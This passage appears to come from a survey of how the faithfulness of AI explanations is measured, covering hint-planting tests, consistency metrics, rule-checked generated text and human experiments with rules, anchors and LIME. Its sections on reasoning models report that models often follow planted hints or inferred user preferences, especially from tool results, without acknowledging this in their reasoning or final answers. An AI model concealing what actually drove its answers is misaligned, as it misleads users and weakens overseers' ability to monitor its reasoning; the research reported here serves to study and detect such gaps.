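In one example, the model is given the description of a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and classifies whether the statement "A tall person in a suit" fits it. Its answer is that the description leaves the matter open, because not all men are tall. After the editor changes "suit" to "blue suit", the model's answer is that the statement contradicts the description. That is reasonable, since the suit is black, but the model's explanation is "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the colour.

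Atanasova and colleagues found at least one failure for 31% to 59% of the test inputs, depending on the dataset and model, when they used both the editor and randomly chosen words. These figures don't estimate how often the explanations are unfaithful. The program tried up to 32 insertions per input and counted the input if any one of them produced a failure, so more attempts could raise the figures. An inserted word may also change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to other words, though Atanasova and colleagues expect this to be rare. The program could also have missed paraphrases of the inserted words, but a manual check of 800 cases found none.

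Their other test builds a new input from the explanation. If the stated reasons are sufficient, the model should give the same answer when it sees only those reasons. One model explained an answer with "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The program turned this into a pair of statements, "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", and the model answered that the second follows from the first, contradicting its explanation. On this kind of task, the program could build a new input for only 39% to 45% of cases, because it relied on explanations that follow known sentence patterns. Roughly a fifth of those cases failed the test. Atanasova and colleagues found no way to build the inputs for a dataset of common-sense questions.

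A metric in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a language model instead of sentence patterns. The model answers a question from the explanation alone, edits the explanation so that the answer should change, and answers again. This works on more kinds of text, but a clumsy edit can give a good explanation a poor score.

### Planting a hint

An experimenter can also plant a hint whose influence is easy to recognise. Parcalabescu and Frank's *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues added a suggested answer to a question, or gave the model examples in which the right answer was always option A. A chain-of-thought explanation fails the test if the hint changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention it. Turpin and colleagues found that explanations often failed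 in this way. Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not recognise the pattern in the examples, and then it shouldn't be expected to report it.

Hints still influence newer models' answers. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a model that was asked a history question about Pope Urban II and Jerusalem. It correctly chose an answer about pilgrimages, but switched to one about trade routes when the question mentioned that a Stanford professor favoured it.

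Most recent work tests reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before answering. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extends the experiment to 12 models with published weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. Young kept the 10,276 cases in which a written hint had moved the model to the suggested answer, and had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's role.

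The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size, measured by the number of active parameters, explained very little of the difference. The kind of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

The final answer a user sees may be much less complete than the model's reasoning. In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. If the bank used such a model, the letter to its customer would correspond to the final answer.

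The same data can yield quite different rates. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three automatic judges to the 10,276 cases:

- A search for fixed phrases, such as "the professor suggested", counted 74.4% of the reasoning texts as faithful.
- The same search, with a panel of three language models deciding the cases it missed, counted 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, told to count only hints that served as a reason for the answer, counted 69.7%.

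The gap was widest for hints that cited an expert's opinion. The search with the panel counted 97.3% of these cases as faithful, and Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9%. A text can mention the expert and then argue for the answer on other grounds, and the two methods differ on whether that counts as faithful. The choice of method also affects how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B is first with the search and panel but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4. Young had no human-labelled cases that could settle which method was right.

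This makes it hard to tell whether models have improved. Young reported a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had reported. But Young's hints were more explicit, the judging criteria differed, and the model may have changed, so comparisons within one experiment are safer.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) make such comparisons for 15 models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave each model a task, such as advising on a vote about resettling refugees, along with clues about the user's preferences, for example that the user is conservative. Each clue appeared either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool, such as an email search. It was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material from which the model had to infer it. A language model then judged whether the answer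 followed the preference and, separately, whether the reasoning contained an explicit decision to tailor the answer to the preference, rather than just a mention of it.

Gema and colleagues combine the two judgements into a rate of unverbalised adoption:

$$\text{UAR} = \text{CFR} \times (1 - \text{VCR}).$$

CFR is the share of answers that follow the preference, and VCR is the share of those answers whose reasoning states the decision to do so. If CFR is 50% and VCR is 60%, then $0.5 \times 0.4 = 20\%$ of all answers follow the preference without stating that decision in their reasoning.

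All 15 models stated the decision less often when the clue came from a tool than when the user's message contained the same words. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. They adopted the preference without saying so 3 to 21 percentage points more often when the clue came from a tool. This is worrying for a bank whose model looks up customers' emails and records, because the reasoning is less complete about material the customer didn't supply in the conversation.

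When Gema and colleagues told the models to name the source of relevant information and state how it shaped the answer, the gap narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because unverbalised adoption of clues in the user's message rose. They also note that they measured what was stated in the reasoning and did not test whether the reasoning caused the answer.

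### Consistency and the process inside the model

Other tests interfere with the reasoning to see whether the answer depends on it. Parcalabescu and Frank describe four such tests by Lanham and colleagues. The tests cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake, replace the text with meaningless filler, or reword the beginning. If the model relied on what it wrote, the answer should change after any of these edits except the rewording.

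Testing an explanation by damaging its text and checking whether the answer changes assumes that the model needs the written reasoning. If the model can answer an easy question without it, damaging the text won't change the answer, even if the text describes a process that the model also carries out internally. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) therefore separates whether the model needs its reasoning from whether an error in the reasoning affects what the model writes next.

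Parcalabescu and Frank raise a more general objection, which also applies to the edits and hints. All these tests compare a model's outputs with one another, so they measure self-consistency. A faithful explanation would have to match the process inside the model, which none of the tests examines. A model's answers and explanations might agree even if separate internal processes produced them. Parcalabescu and Frank consider consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

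Parcalabescu and Frank ran the tests on 11 language models and five tasks, with 100 examples each, to see how far the tests agree. For one model on one task, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. On each test that interferes with chain-of-thought explanations, either all or almost none of the explanations from GPT-2, an old and weak model, passed. GPT-2 hardly reacts to changes in its input, which counts as a pass when the change is a hint or a rewording and as a failure when it is an inserted mistake. Parcalabescu and Frank also proposed CC-SHAP, a measure that estimates how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, and compares the two patterns. They say that CC-SHAP, like the other tests, measures self-consistency, but that it comes closer to the model's workings.

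Disagreement among tests doesn't show which is wrong, so Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried the tests on models whose reasons they had set themselves. They made one version of a model treat Rihanna as a researcher and another treat her as a lawyer, mostly by adding such facts to the prompt. Both versions should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but the explanation "because she is a researcher" is faithful only for the first. A good test should give the faithful explanation the higher score, and guessing would get this right half the time.

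The results varied widely between models and tasks. On fact-checking questions, the filler test identified the faithful explanation 82% of the time for one model and 28% for another. Rewording was the most reliable test, but it did better than chance in only five of eight combinations of model and task. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, no test did significantly better than chance.

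Some of the scores understate how well the tests work. The inserted-word test scored zero throughout, probably because Zaman and Srivastava count a tie as a failure, and a pass-or-fail test often gives both explanations the same result. When they replaced pass or fail with a sliding scale for the test that cuts reasoning short, its score on fact-checking rose from 3% to 75%. In the analogy task, planting the facts often seemed to fail, so low scores there may not reflect flaws in the tests. Even so, a test that works for some models and fails for others is a poor basis for certifying a new one.

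Training a model to pass one test doesn't reliably help with the others. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to do better on individual tests. Four of the tests damage or reword the model's reasoning, and training for one of these improved the score on another in 96 of 144 comparisons. A different test makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind one step of its reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. Training for this test helped more consistently, improving scores on the other kinds of test in 47 of 55 comparisons.

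Unlearning partly answers the objection about self-consistency, but it can only examine reasons stated in the text. It would not reveal that the bank's model relies on recent credit applications if the explanation never mentions them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) identifies this as a limitation of current metrics in general and calls for ways to evaluate what explanations omit.

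In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) record the activity in each of a model's layers while it writes and translate it into words. A classifier then uses these words to detect unfaithful reasoning. But the classifier has to learn from examples that someone has already labelled as faithful or unfaithful, so it inherits any mistakes in the labels.

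### Letting a language model write but not decide

These difficulties arise because nobody knows the model's real reasons. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, avoids the problem by keeping the language model out of the decision. Klymenko's system monitors industrial equipment. When a reading such as a tank level differs from the expected value, conventional detection programs attribute the difference to a change in the process, a faulty instrument or data corrupted in transit, or they leave the cause undetermined. A language model then receives the decision and the evidence for it and writes a short explanation for the operator.

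A program checks each explanation against six rules:

- **Format:** the reply must have the required fields, in a layout that software can read.
- **Cause:** it must name the cause that the detectors chose.
- **Numbers:** every number in the explanation must occur in the facts supplied, allowing for rounding.
- **Next step:** the recommended check must be on a list of checks permitted for that cause.
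- **No contradiction:** no sentence may assert a different cause, which the program checks with lists of phrases.
- **Length:** the explanation may have at most 80 words.

For the rule on numbers, a number $x$ written with $d$ decimals passes if the facts contain a number $a$ such that

$$|x - a| \leq \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 10^{-d}.$$

If the facts contain 4.23, the explanation may include 4.2 but not 4.3. When a reply breaks any rule, or the language model doesn't respond, the operator sees a fixed template filled in with the cause and the evidence. The template always passes, so every text the operator sees satisfies all six rules.

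The bank could control its chatbot in the same way. If a letter quoted the wrong income limit or gave a different reason, the bank would send the applicant the plain rule instead. The bank would still need to test the rule itself, since these checks only compare the letter with the rule.

Klymenko ran four language models on 260 simulated incidents, using two software frameworks for one of the models. Of the 1,300 explanations, 1,296 passed, and the other four lacked a closing bracket. The detectors had chosen the wrong cause in 26 of the incidents, and every accepted explanation of those incidents repeated the mistake, as the rules require. When the language models were given the detectors' evidence without the verdict, they chose the right cause in 47% to 59% of incidents, compared with 90% for the detectors.

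The rules don't check whether the prose describes the evidence correctly, so Klymenko read 50 of the accepted explanations and rated 46 as faithful. The other four all came from one model, Qwen2.5 7B, which had written 20 of the 50. Three of them described an instrument as biased when the evidence showed that its readings had become noisier. The fourth described a sudden jump as "bias or drift". All four named the right general cause, an instrument fault, so they satisfied the rule on causes. A stricter rule could also check the specific fault, but only where the evidence identifies one.

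The program could also accept a correct number used with the wrong meaning. Two explanations said that a reading had been stuck for 40 seconds, when 40 seconds was the time between the first alarm and the detectors' decision. The program accepted the number because it appeared in the facts. Klymenko noted the error but did not count these two explanations as unfaithful, which shows how much the figure of 46 depends on the only rater, who had also built the system.

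An explanation can also pass both the rules and the audit while telling the operator very little. Eight of the ten rated explanations from the smallest model only restated what the cause means, so they would be equally true of any other incident with the same cause. The larger models quoted a measurement more often, but Klymenko did not test whether operators found any of the explanations useful.

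## Experiments with people reading rules

Readers can handle more complex rules for some tasks than for others. A loan officer who checks one refusal against the bank's rule has an easier job than an applicant who wants to know what would have changed the outcome. Experiments measure such differences by timing readers and counting their mistakes. Some also test whether a rule helps readers predict what a working system will do, and whether it makes them trust that system too much.

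### What slows readers down

Narayanan and colleagues ran the first experiments with invented aliens, using only the consistency task. They recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and kept 452. Almost all of the others had failed the practice questions. Lage and colleagues then added simulation and counterfactual questions. They ran six experiments with 150 recruits each, testing each of three kinds of complexity once with recipes and once with medicines. Only 367 of the 900 recruits met the inclusion criteria, which again depended mainly on the practice questions.

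Participants could see the rules and the facts about the alien while they answered. Lage and colleagues varied the rules in three ways:

- **Length:** the decision set had 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in the result of each line.
- **New concepts:** the reader needed 1, 3 or 5 invented concepts to reach the answer.
- **Repetition:** each condition appeared 2 to 5 times.

In one decision set, Narayanan and colleagues introduced a new concept, "windy", which meant checking the news or coughing, and used it as a condition in a later line. A reader who knew that the alien was coughing had to find the definition before applying that line. In other versions, the concept had no name, and the later line contained the words "checking the news or coughing".

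Lage and colleagues estimated how much each change added to the time people took to answer correctly:

| Change to the rules | Recipes (seconds) | Medicines (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term in each result | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Leaving the concepts unnamed | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of each condition | +0.9 | +1.9 |

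Adding concepts and leaving them unnamed each had a statistically significant effect with both recipes and medicines. Repetition had no significant effect with either. The evidence on length is less clear, because the paper's text describes its effect as significant only for recipes, but the p-values in its table point to medicines instead. Narayanan and colleagues had estimated 3.3 to 3.8 seconds per extra line, about three times as much, so the time each line adds probably depends on the task. In both studies, a new concept added more time than an extra line.

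The researchers had expected people to read faster with named concepts, which break a long line into simpler pieces. Unnamed concepts may have been faster because a reader can work them out within a single line, without searching for a definition. If the bank defined "unsettled applicant" in one rule and used the term in another, writing out the conditions instead would probably save readers time. A term that readers already know, such as "self-employed", might work differently. The aliens' concepts were new to everyone, and Lage and colleagues leave the effect of familiarity open.

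No kind of complexity significantly changed accuracy in Lage and colleagues' experiments, but this doesn't mean that people can follow rules of any complexity without mistakes. The instructions put accuracy before speed, so participants could take longer over harder rules. In pilot studies with time pressure, accuracy was much lower. The practice questions had also screened out many of the people most likely to make mistakes. Narayanan and colleagues did find two significant effects on accuracy, both in tasks about medicines. People made slightly more mistakes with longer explanations and slightly fewer with more new concepts.

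The type of question made more difference. Counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, depending on the experiment. In the experiments on length, the odds of answering a counterfactual question correctly were about a quarter of the odds for a simulation question when the rules were about medicines, and under a fifth when they were about recipes. This matters for the refused applicant, because "Would I have got the loan if I had been in my job for longer?" is a counterfactual question.

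All of these results concern how well people can use the rules. The rules were written by hand and did not describe an actual model, so a short false rule would have scored as well as a short true one.

Both papers also mention, without giving figures, that decision sets seemed easier to follow in pilot studies when written as rules than as paragraphs. Those paragraphs contained the same rules in a different layout, whereas the bank's paragraph leaves its conditions vague. The remark is a reason to compare rules with generated text properly, but it can't replace that comparison.

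Layout alone can make a large difference to how quickly people use rules. In *Visualizing Rule Sets*, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) gave 338 people the same 18 rules, each person seeing one of four layouts. An algorithm had produced the rules from diabetes data. Participants in a pilot study answered from intuition without paying much attention to the rules, so the researchers renamed the features after minerals and invented a disease. With an ordinary list of text rules, people took over 40 seconds to work out which prediction was most common for a given patient. Giving each feature its own column saved 18 to 19 seconds, and accuracy stayed close to 100% in every layout. Replacing the words with graphical symbols saved at most about one second more. The columns also saved 7 to 11 seconds when people had to work out what high-risk patients had in common.

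A bank could therefore help people read its rules faster without changing the rules themselves. Shortening the rules is riskier, because it can change what they predict. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) takes equations that predict loan default or fraud and simplifies them step by step. One equation with 42 features becomes a sentence that uses seven.

One worked example has three signs of risk: heavy use of credit, a short time in the current job and young age. A scorecard gives these 5, 3 and 1 points, based on their strength in the original equation, and flags anyone with at least 6 points. A simpler version, the tally, counts each sign equally and flags anyone with at least two. A young applicant who is new in her job but uses little credit has 4 points on the scorecard and passes, but the tally flags her.

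Finance professionals and AI researchers found the simplified rules easier to read, though their preferences varied by profession. On four financial datasets, Lumadjeng and colleagues found that simplified rules could still classify cases well even when they no longer reproduced the original model faithfully. This is a problem if a bank keeps the long equation as its model and uses the short rule only to explain it, because customers then get a more readable but less accurate explanation. It is not a problem if the bank adopts the short rule as its model.

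### Knowing when a rule applies

A reader can tell from a rule when it doesn't apply, as with the applicant who has nine years in her job. Many other explanations don't show when they stop applying. LIME, an earlier method by Ribeiro and colleagues, explains an output by giving each feature a positive or negative weight, based on how the model behaves near one input. Suppose it gave low income and short employment large weights towards refusal. The reader would have to guess whether the same weights hold for that applicant, and then add them up mentally.

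Ribeiro and colleagues call this problem unclear coverage, and the word "not" in their film review is another example. They therefore expected people to make fewer confident mistakes with anchors than with LIME.

The researchers tested this on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Each student worked with two models, one predicting incomes and the other reoffending, and saw anchors for one and LIME weights for the other. For each model, the student browsed ten predictions, then predicted the model's output for ten random new cases. The student did this again with ten more random cases after seeing one explanation, and again after seeing a second. The students also predicted how another model would answer questions about two pictures, 20 before seeing explanations and 20 after. They were told to make a prediction only if they were very confident, and otherwise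 to choose "I don't know".

Coverage here is the share of cases that participants were willing to predict, and precision is the share of those predictions that were right. The results after one explanation were:

| Task | Explanation | Coverage | Precision | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 29.8 |
| | LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 28.5 |
| | Anchor | 43.1% | 100.0% | 13.0 |
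| Reoffending | None | 63.5% | 83.1% | 35.7 |
| | LIME | 55.4% | 98.1% | 24.6 |
| | Anchor | 24.6% | 97.8% | 14.4 |
| First picture | None | 39.8% | 61.5% | 18.7 |
| | LIME | 71.5% | 57.5% | 8.6 |
| | Anchor | 31.9% | 93.0% | 5.4 |
| Second picture | None | 30.8% | 68.4% | 13.9 |
| | LIME | 54.2% | 76.3% | 11.1 |
| | Anchor | 27.3% | 98.9% | 3.7 |

With anchors, people were quick and rarely wrong, but they made far fewer predictions. Multiplying coverage by precision gives a rough idea of the trade-off. For the first picture, people with LIME weights predicted about 41% of all answers correctly and 30% wrongly, while people with anchors predicted about 30% correctly and only 2% wrongly. Anchors are clearly better if a confident mistake is harmful, as it would be for someone deciding whether to rely on a medical model. If "I don't know" is as bad as a mistake, LIME is better for this picture.

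After participants saw a second explanation on the income task, their precision with anchors fell to 87.4% as coverage rose to 62.3%. With LIME, precision was 89.9% and coverage was 78.5%, both higher than with anchors, but people took more than three times as long to use it. On the reoffending task, precision with LIME dropped from 98.1% after one explanation to 72.9% after two, while precision with anchors stayed at 95.8%. With so few participants and ten cases per round, some of these changes may be due to chance.

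Participants may also have used more than the anchors. They predicted 43.1% of the income cases after seeing one anchor, although an average anchor for that dataset covers only 7.6% to 10.7% of cases, depending on the model. Either the anchors in the study were unusually broad, or people also relied on the ten predictions they had browsed. The study also does not show how readers would handle the conflicts that Siala and colleagues later found, because nobody saw more than two anchors for a model.

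In a poll afterwards, 21 of the 26 preferred anchors, and 24 thought anchors made them more precise. The other two thought they had been more precise with LIME, but they had done better with anchors.

Students of machine learning are also unusual readers. *Dataset resulting from the user study on comprehensibility of explainable AI algorithms* (Bobek, Korycińska and colleagues, 2024) provides interviews with a wider group. In them, 13 mushroom experts and 26 students from various fields thought aloud while reading anchors and other explanations of a model that classifies mushrooms as edible or not. The paper describes the interviews and data but doesn't report how well each group understood the anchors.

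### Naming the reason and predicting the outcome

Readers might also learn something from a rule that they can use when they no longer see it. To test this, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, asked 45 people without diabetes to imagine that they had type 1 diabetes. A fictitious system advised them to take more or less insulin than usual. Each situation listed three factors, such as planned exercise, hours of sleep and temperature, and the system applied fixed rules to them.

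A third of the participants received rules that contrasted the advice with an alternative. For example, they might read that the system advises a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees, and that it would have advised a normal dose above 30 degrees. Another third read about two earlier situations, a similar one where the same advice had been right and a different one where other advice had been right. The rest received no explanation. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, so the experiment tested two styles of explanation, not a method for producing them.

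After 18 practice situations, participants saw 30 new ones without advice or explanations. For each, they predicted the system's advice and named the factor that decided it. People who had read rules named the decisive factor correctly significantly more often than the other two groups, but were not significantly better at predicting the advice.

This result calls for caution because each group had only 15 people and the situations were fairly intuitive. Even without explanations, people named the right factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. There were also only two possible pieces of advice, so guessing would have been right half the time, which left less room for an explanation to help. But participants who had read either style of explanation said they found it hard to apply what they had learned to new situations, and several wanted to know why a rule held.

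Participants who were given rules rated their own understanding significantly higher than those given no explanations, but these ratings had almost no correlation with how well people predicted the advice (−0.007, where 0 is no linear relation and 1 is a perfect match). With 45 people, the study could have missed a weak correlation, but probably not a strong one. A bank that only asked its customers whether they understood the rule would therefore learn very little about whether they could predict its decisions.

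A more recent experiment found a similar gap between stating a rule and using it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) asked participants to describe an AI system's rule and predict its outputs. In one group, 12 of the 14 people who described the rule correctly predicted at least 80% of the outputs. In a group given less accurate explanations, only 8 of the 17 who described it correctly did. Even a brief mention of "peaks" could count as a correct description, so some of the 17 may not have fully understood the rule.

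Memory may explain part of the result on insulin. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people predict the outputs of a small neural network that sorted either wines or mushrooms into two types. Some people received rules as a decision tree, some received weights, and others received a mixture. The explanation was visible in some trials and hidden in others.

With the tree in view, people predicted 78.7% of the outputs correctly for mushrooms and 74.8% for wines. With the tree hidden, they got 63.9% right for both, where guessing would give 50%. Hiding the explanation made no significant difference for people given weights instead of a tree. In think-aloud sessions with 24 other participants, people who tried to recall the tree retraced it from the top and sometimes used the wrong number. For example, one compared a value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72.

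The participants in the insulin study also had to predict from memory, so they may have understood the rules but later forgotten the thresholds. The two experiments differ too much to show whether this happened, because each tree described the network's behaviour in general, while each insulin rule explained a single piece of advice. Still, a bank that wants its loan officers to use rules should keep the rules on their screens rather than rely on a training session.

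Bin Rawshan and colleagues also found mixed results, which are a reason not to generalise from the success of anchors over LIME. People predicted the mushroom network better with rules (78.7%) than with weights (65.6%) when they could see the explanation, but they predicted the wine network better with weights (72.3%) than with rules (63.9%) when it was hidden. The researchers suggest that the mushroom data suited rules because its features affect the outcome less regularly and its tree was slightly smaller. Earlier comparisons also conflict, and in one broader study LIME helped people predict a model more than rules did.

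The same participants also had to change one feature of a wine or mushroom so that the network's output would change. For wines, people given rules succeeded 26.8% of the time, compared with 43.6% for people given weights, even though the rules contain the exact thresholds. For mushrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly.

The thresholds came from the tree, not the network. The two gave the same outcome in 90% of the cases in the experiment, but their outcomes could still change at different points. People with rules made smaller changes, probably because they aimed just past a threshold they remembered. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues simulated the participants' reasoning, larger changes succeeded more often, which they take to mean that the boundaries differ substantially. Similarly, an applicant who reads that the bank refuses people with incomes below $30,000 might raise hers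 to $30,500 and still be refused, even though she read the rule correctly, because the model's threshold is higher.

### Following advice that is wrong

An explanation should help people notice when a system is wrong. In another experiment, van der Waa and colleagues gave 45 new participants a system that was wrong a third of the time because it used slightly wrong thresholds for three factors. For example, it took heat into account only above 31 degrees instead of 26. In 18 practice situations, participants chose a dose and then learned whether they had been right. They then made 30 more decisions with the system's advice and either a rule, examples or no explanation.

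The rules gave readers a chance to catch the mistakes, because a wrong threshold was visible in the rule. But people with rules did not make significantly more correct decisions than the others, and neither did people with examples. Both groups followed the advice more often than people without explanations, whether the advice was right or wrong.

The evidence for this effect is much stronger for examples (p < 0.001) than for rules (p = 0.049). The analysis also leaves out one person who was shown rules and followed the advice only a third of the time, which affected the results. It is therefore fairly clear that examples persuaded people, but the finding for rules could easily change in a larger experiment.

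Participants also misjudged the system's reliability. On average, they estimated that it was right 74.8% of the time, when the true figure was 66.7%. Participants in the earlier experiment, where the system was always right and they received no feedback, gave almost the same estimate, 75.2%.

*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) tested explanations of predictions about business processes on two groups of participants, one in a high-accuracy condition and one in a low-accuracy condition. Explanations that listed the importance of each feature made the low-accuracy group agree with the system less. In the high-accuracy group, explanations had little influence on agreement. Participants were most satisfied with rule-based explanations and found them the easiest to understand, but no style of explanation significantly changed their confidence in their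 decisions.

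## Experiments with people reading generated text

The bank could show a hundred people its paragraph about "modest" income and ask them to say whether it is convincing, predict what the model will do with another applicant, or decide whether the refusal was a mistake. Researchers have run all three kinds of experiment on generated text, and the results differ so much that a good score on one is poor evidence about the others.

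### Rating the text

Ratings are the easiest human judgements to collect. In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) compared ratings of explanations with how much the same explanations helped another model. They used common-sense questions with five possible answers, and each explanation argued for or against one answer. Two versions of GPT-2 wrote the explanations, one trained only to write them and the other also trained to judge the answers. Three of the researchers read the explanations for 200 samples and noted, among other things, whether each gave valid reasoning.

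The raters accepted 28.5% of the explanations from the first version as valid, but only 10.7% of those from the second. Kunz and colleagues then gave the explanations to BERT, a language model that had to pick the right answer. After training on explanations of the same kind, BERT was right 46.0% of the time with the better-rated explanations and 46.8% with the worse-rated ones. It was right 33.8% of the time without explanations, so both sets helped by about the same amount despite their different ratings.

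One question was how an archaeologist felt about artifacts he knew were fake, and the proposed answer was "painful memories". The first version of GPT-2 generated the objection "Painful memories is not a feeling." The second generated a statement that anyone "in fear of being embarrassed" is known as a bad person. This makes no sense as an argument, but the researchers suggest that words like "fear" and "embarrassed" could have helped BERT find better answers.

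On the easier task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the raters accepted over two-thirds of the explanations. BERT did slightly worse with the explanations (about 86.5%) than without them (89.8%).

The obvious weakness of this study is its use of BERT in place of people. A stray word that helps BERT may not help a bank customer. The study also measured whether explanations helped to find the right answer, not whether they helped to predict the answers of the model that wrote them.

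*Do Models Explain Themselves?* comes closer to what the bank would want to know. For each question, people rated the plausibility of four explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers compared these ratings with simulation precision, the share of readers' predictions that matched the model's answers to new questions. The correlation was 0.012, which is practically zero. Raters often disagreed, but their scores still correlated with one another at 0.388, so noisy ratings can't fully explain the result. Developers commonly train language models to produce text that people approve of, which could make explanations more likeable without making them a better guide to the model.

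### Predicting the model's other answers

The same paper introduced counterfactual simulation for free-form explanations. In its main example, GPT-4 answers the question "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" The test then has four steps:

1. GPT-4 answers yes, and explains that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork and that a BLT contains bacon.
2. A language model writes follow-up questions that the explanation seems to settle, such as whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca.
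3. Readers infer GPT-4's answer from the explanation, which here is yes. If the explanation doesn't settle a question, they discard it.
4. GPT-4 answers the follow-up question, and the researchers compare its answer with the readers' prediction.

GPT-4 answered no. Its explanation was coherent and the background facts were correct, but it misled readers about how GPT-4 would answer a closely related question.

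The readers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had answered at least 9 of 11 qualifying questions correctly. On yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, their predictions were correct about 80% of the time. GPT-4's explanations did somewhat better than GPT-3.5's. Because the model writes chain-of-thought explanations before it answers, the researchers had expected them to do better than post-hoc ones, but they found no clear difference.

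They also checked that the test could detect a bad explanation. When they made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, simulation precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

As with anchors, precision alone would reward explanations that apply to almost nothing. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* therefore adds a second measure, simulation generality, which is high when an explanation settles a varied set of questions. If $C^*$ is the set of follow-up questions that the explanation settles, and $\alpha(x', x'')$ is the similarity of two of them, then

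$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C^*|(|C^*|-1)} \sum_{x' \neq x''} \alpha(x', x'').$$

The fraction and the sum give the average similarity over all pairs of questions. Three questions with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have an average of 0.8, so the generality is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. "Humans do not consume meat" would score higher than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it is relevant to more kinds of question. Generality had almost no correlation with precision, so neither measure can replace the other.

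The 80% figure is hard to interpret because the experiment had no group that made predictions without explanations, and a reader who knows the facts can often guess what GPT-4 will answer. It also excludes the roughly 41% of follow-up questions that readers discarded. If readers had guessed GPT-4's answers to those questions and been right half the time, their overall accuracy would have been about two-thirds.

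Yes-or-no answers are also unusually easy to predict. Nobody could predict the exact wording of a news summary, however good the explanation. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, got round this by asking only whether the explanation narrows down what the output will contain. A language model splits the explanation into small units of information, such as "the key event" or "quotes". If all of these occur in a new article, the explanation applies to it. Precision is then the share of the units that turn up in the new summary:

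$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\{a \in e_x : a \in M(x')\}|}{|\{a \in e_x\}|},$$

where $e_x$ is the set of units in the explanation and $M(x')$ is the model's output for the new input $x'$. An explanation with four units, three of which appear in the summary, scores 75%.

Groups of three students did the checking for each of two tasks. For GPT-4 Turbo's news summaries, precision was 81% with chain-of-thought explanations and 89% with post-hoc ones. For answers to patients' medical questions, it was 51% and 59%, respectively. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that medical advice is harder to predict because small details change it. For example, the advice for chest pain during exercise might be to train less hard, but if the question mentions a caffeine supplement, the advice might be to stop taking it.

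Part of the gap may come from the procedure. The language model split 96% of the news explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones. It once listed "possible heat-induced asthma" as a symptom when the explanation gave it as a cause. To check the scoring, the researchers gave the model its original explanation while it answered the new question, and precision rose to 100%. They take this to mean that the low medical scores reflect the model's behaviour, but the check does not show that the explanations were split correctly.

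The high news scores are less impressive because nearly any summary mentions the key event, which a reader could predict without an explanation. Again, there was no comparison group. The students checked whether each unit appeared in the input and the output, rather than making their own predictions, so the study measures whether the model followed its explanation, and only indirectly whether readers would form the right expectations.

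### Predictions with and without an explanation

Hong and Roth (2026) made the missing comparison in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, a separate study from their work on templates. They had 28 student volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Most of the volunteers used language models a lot, but only two knew explainable AI in depth.

Each volunteer first saw a starter question, GPT-4's answer to it and a follow-up question. They guessed GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote down their reasoning. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. They always had to choose yes or no, even if they had no idea.

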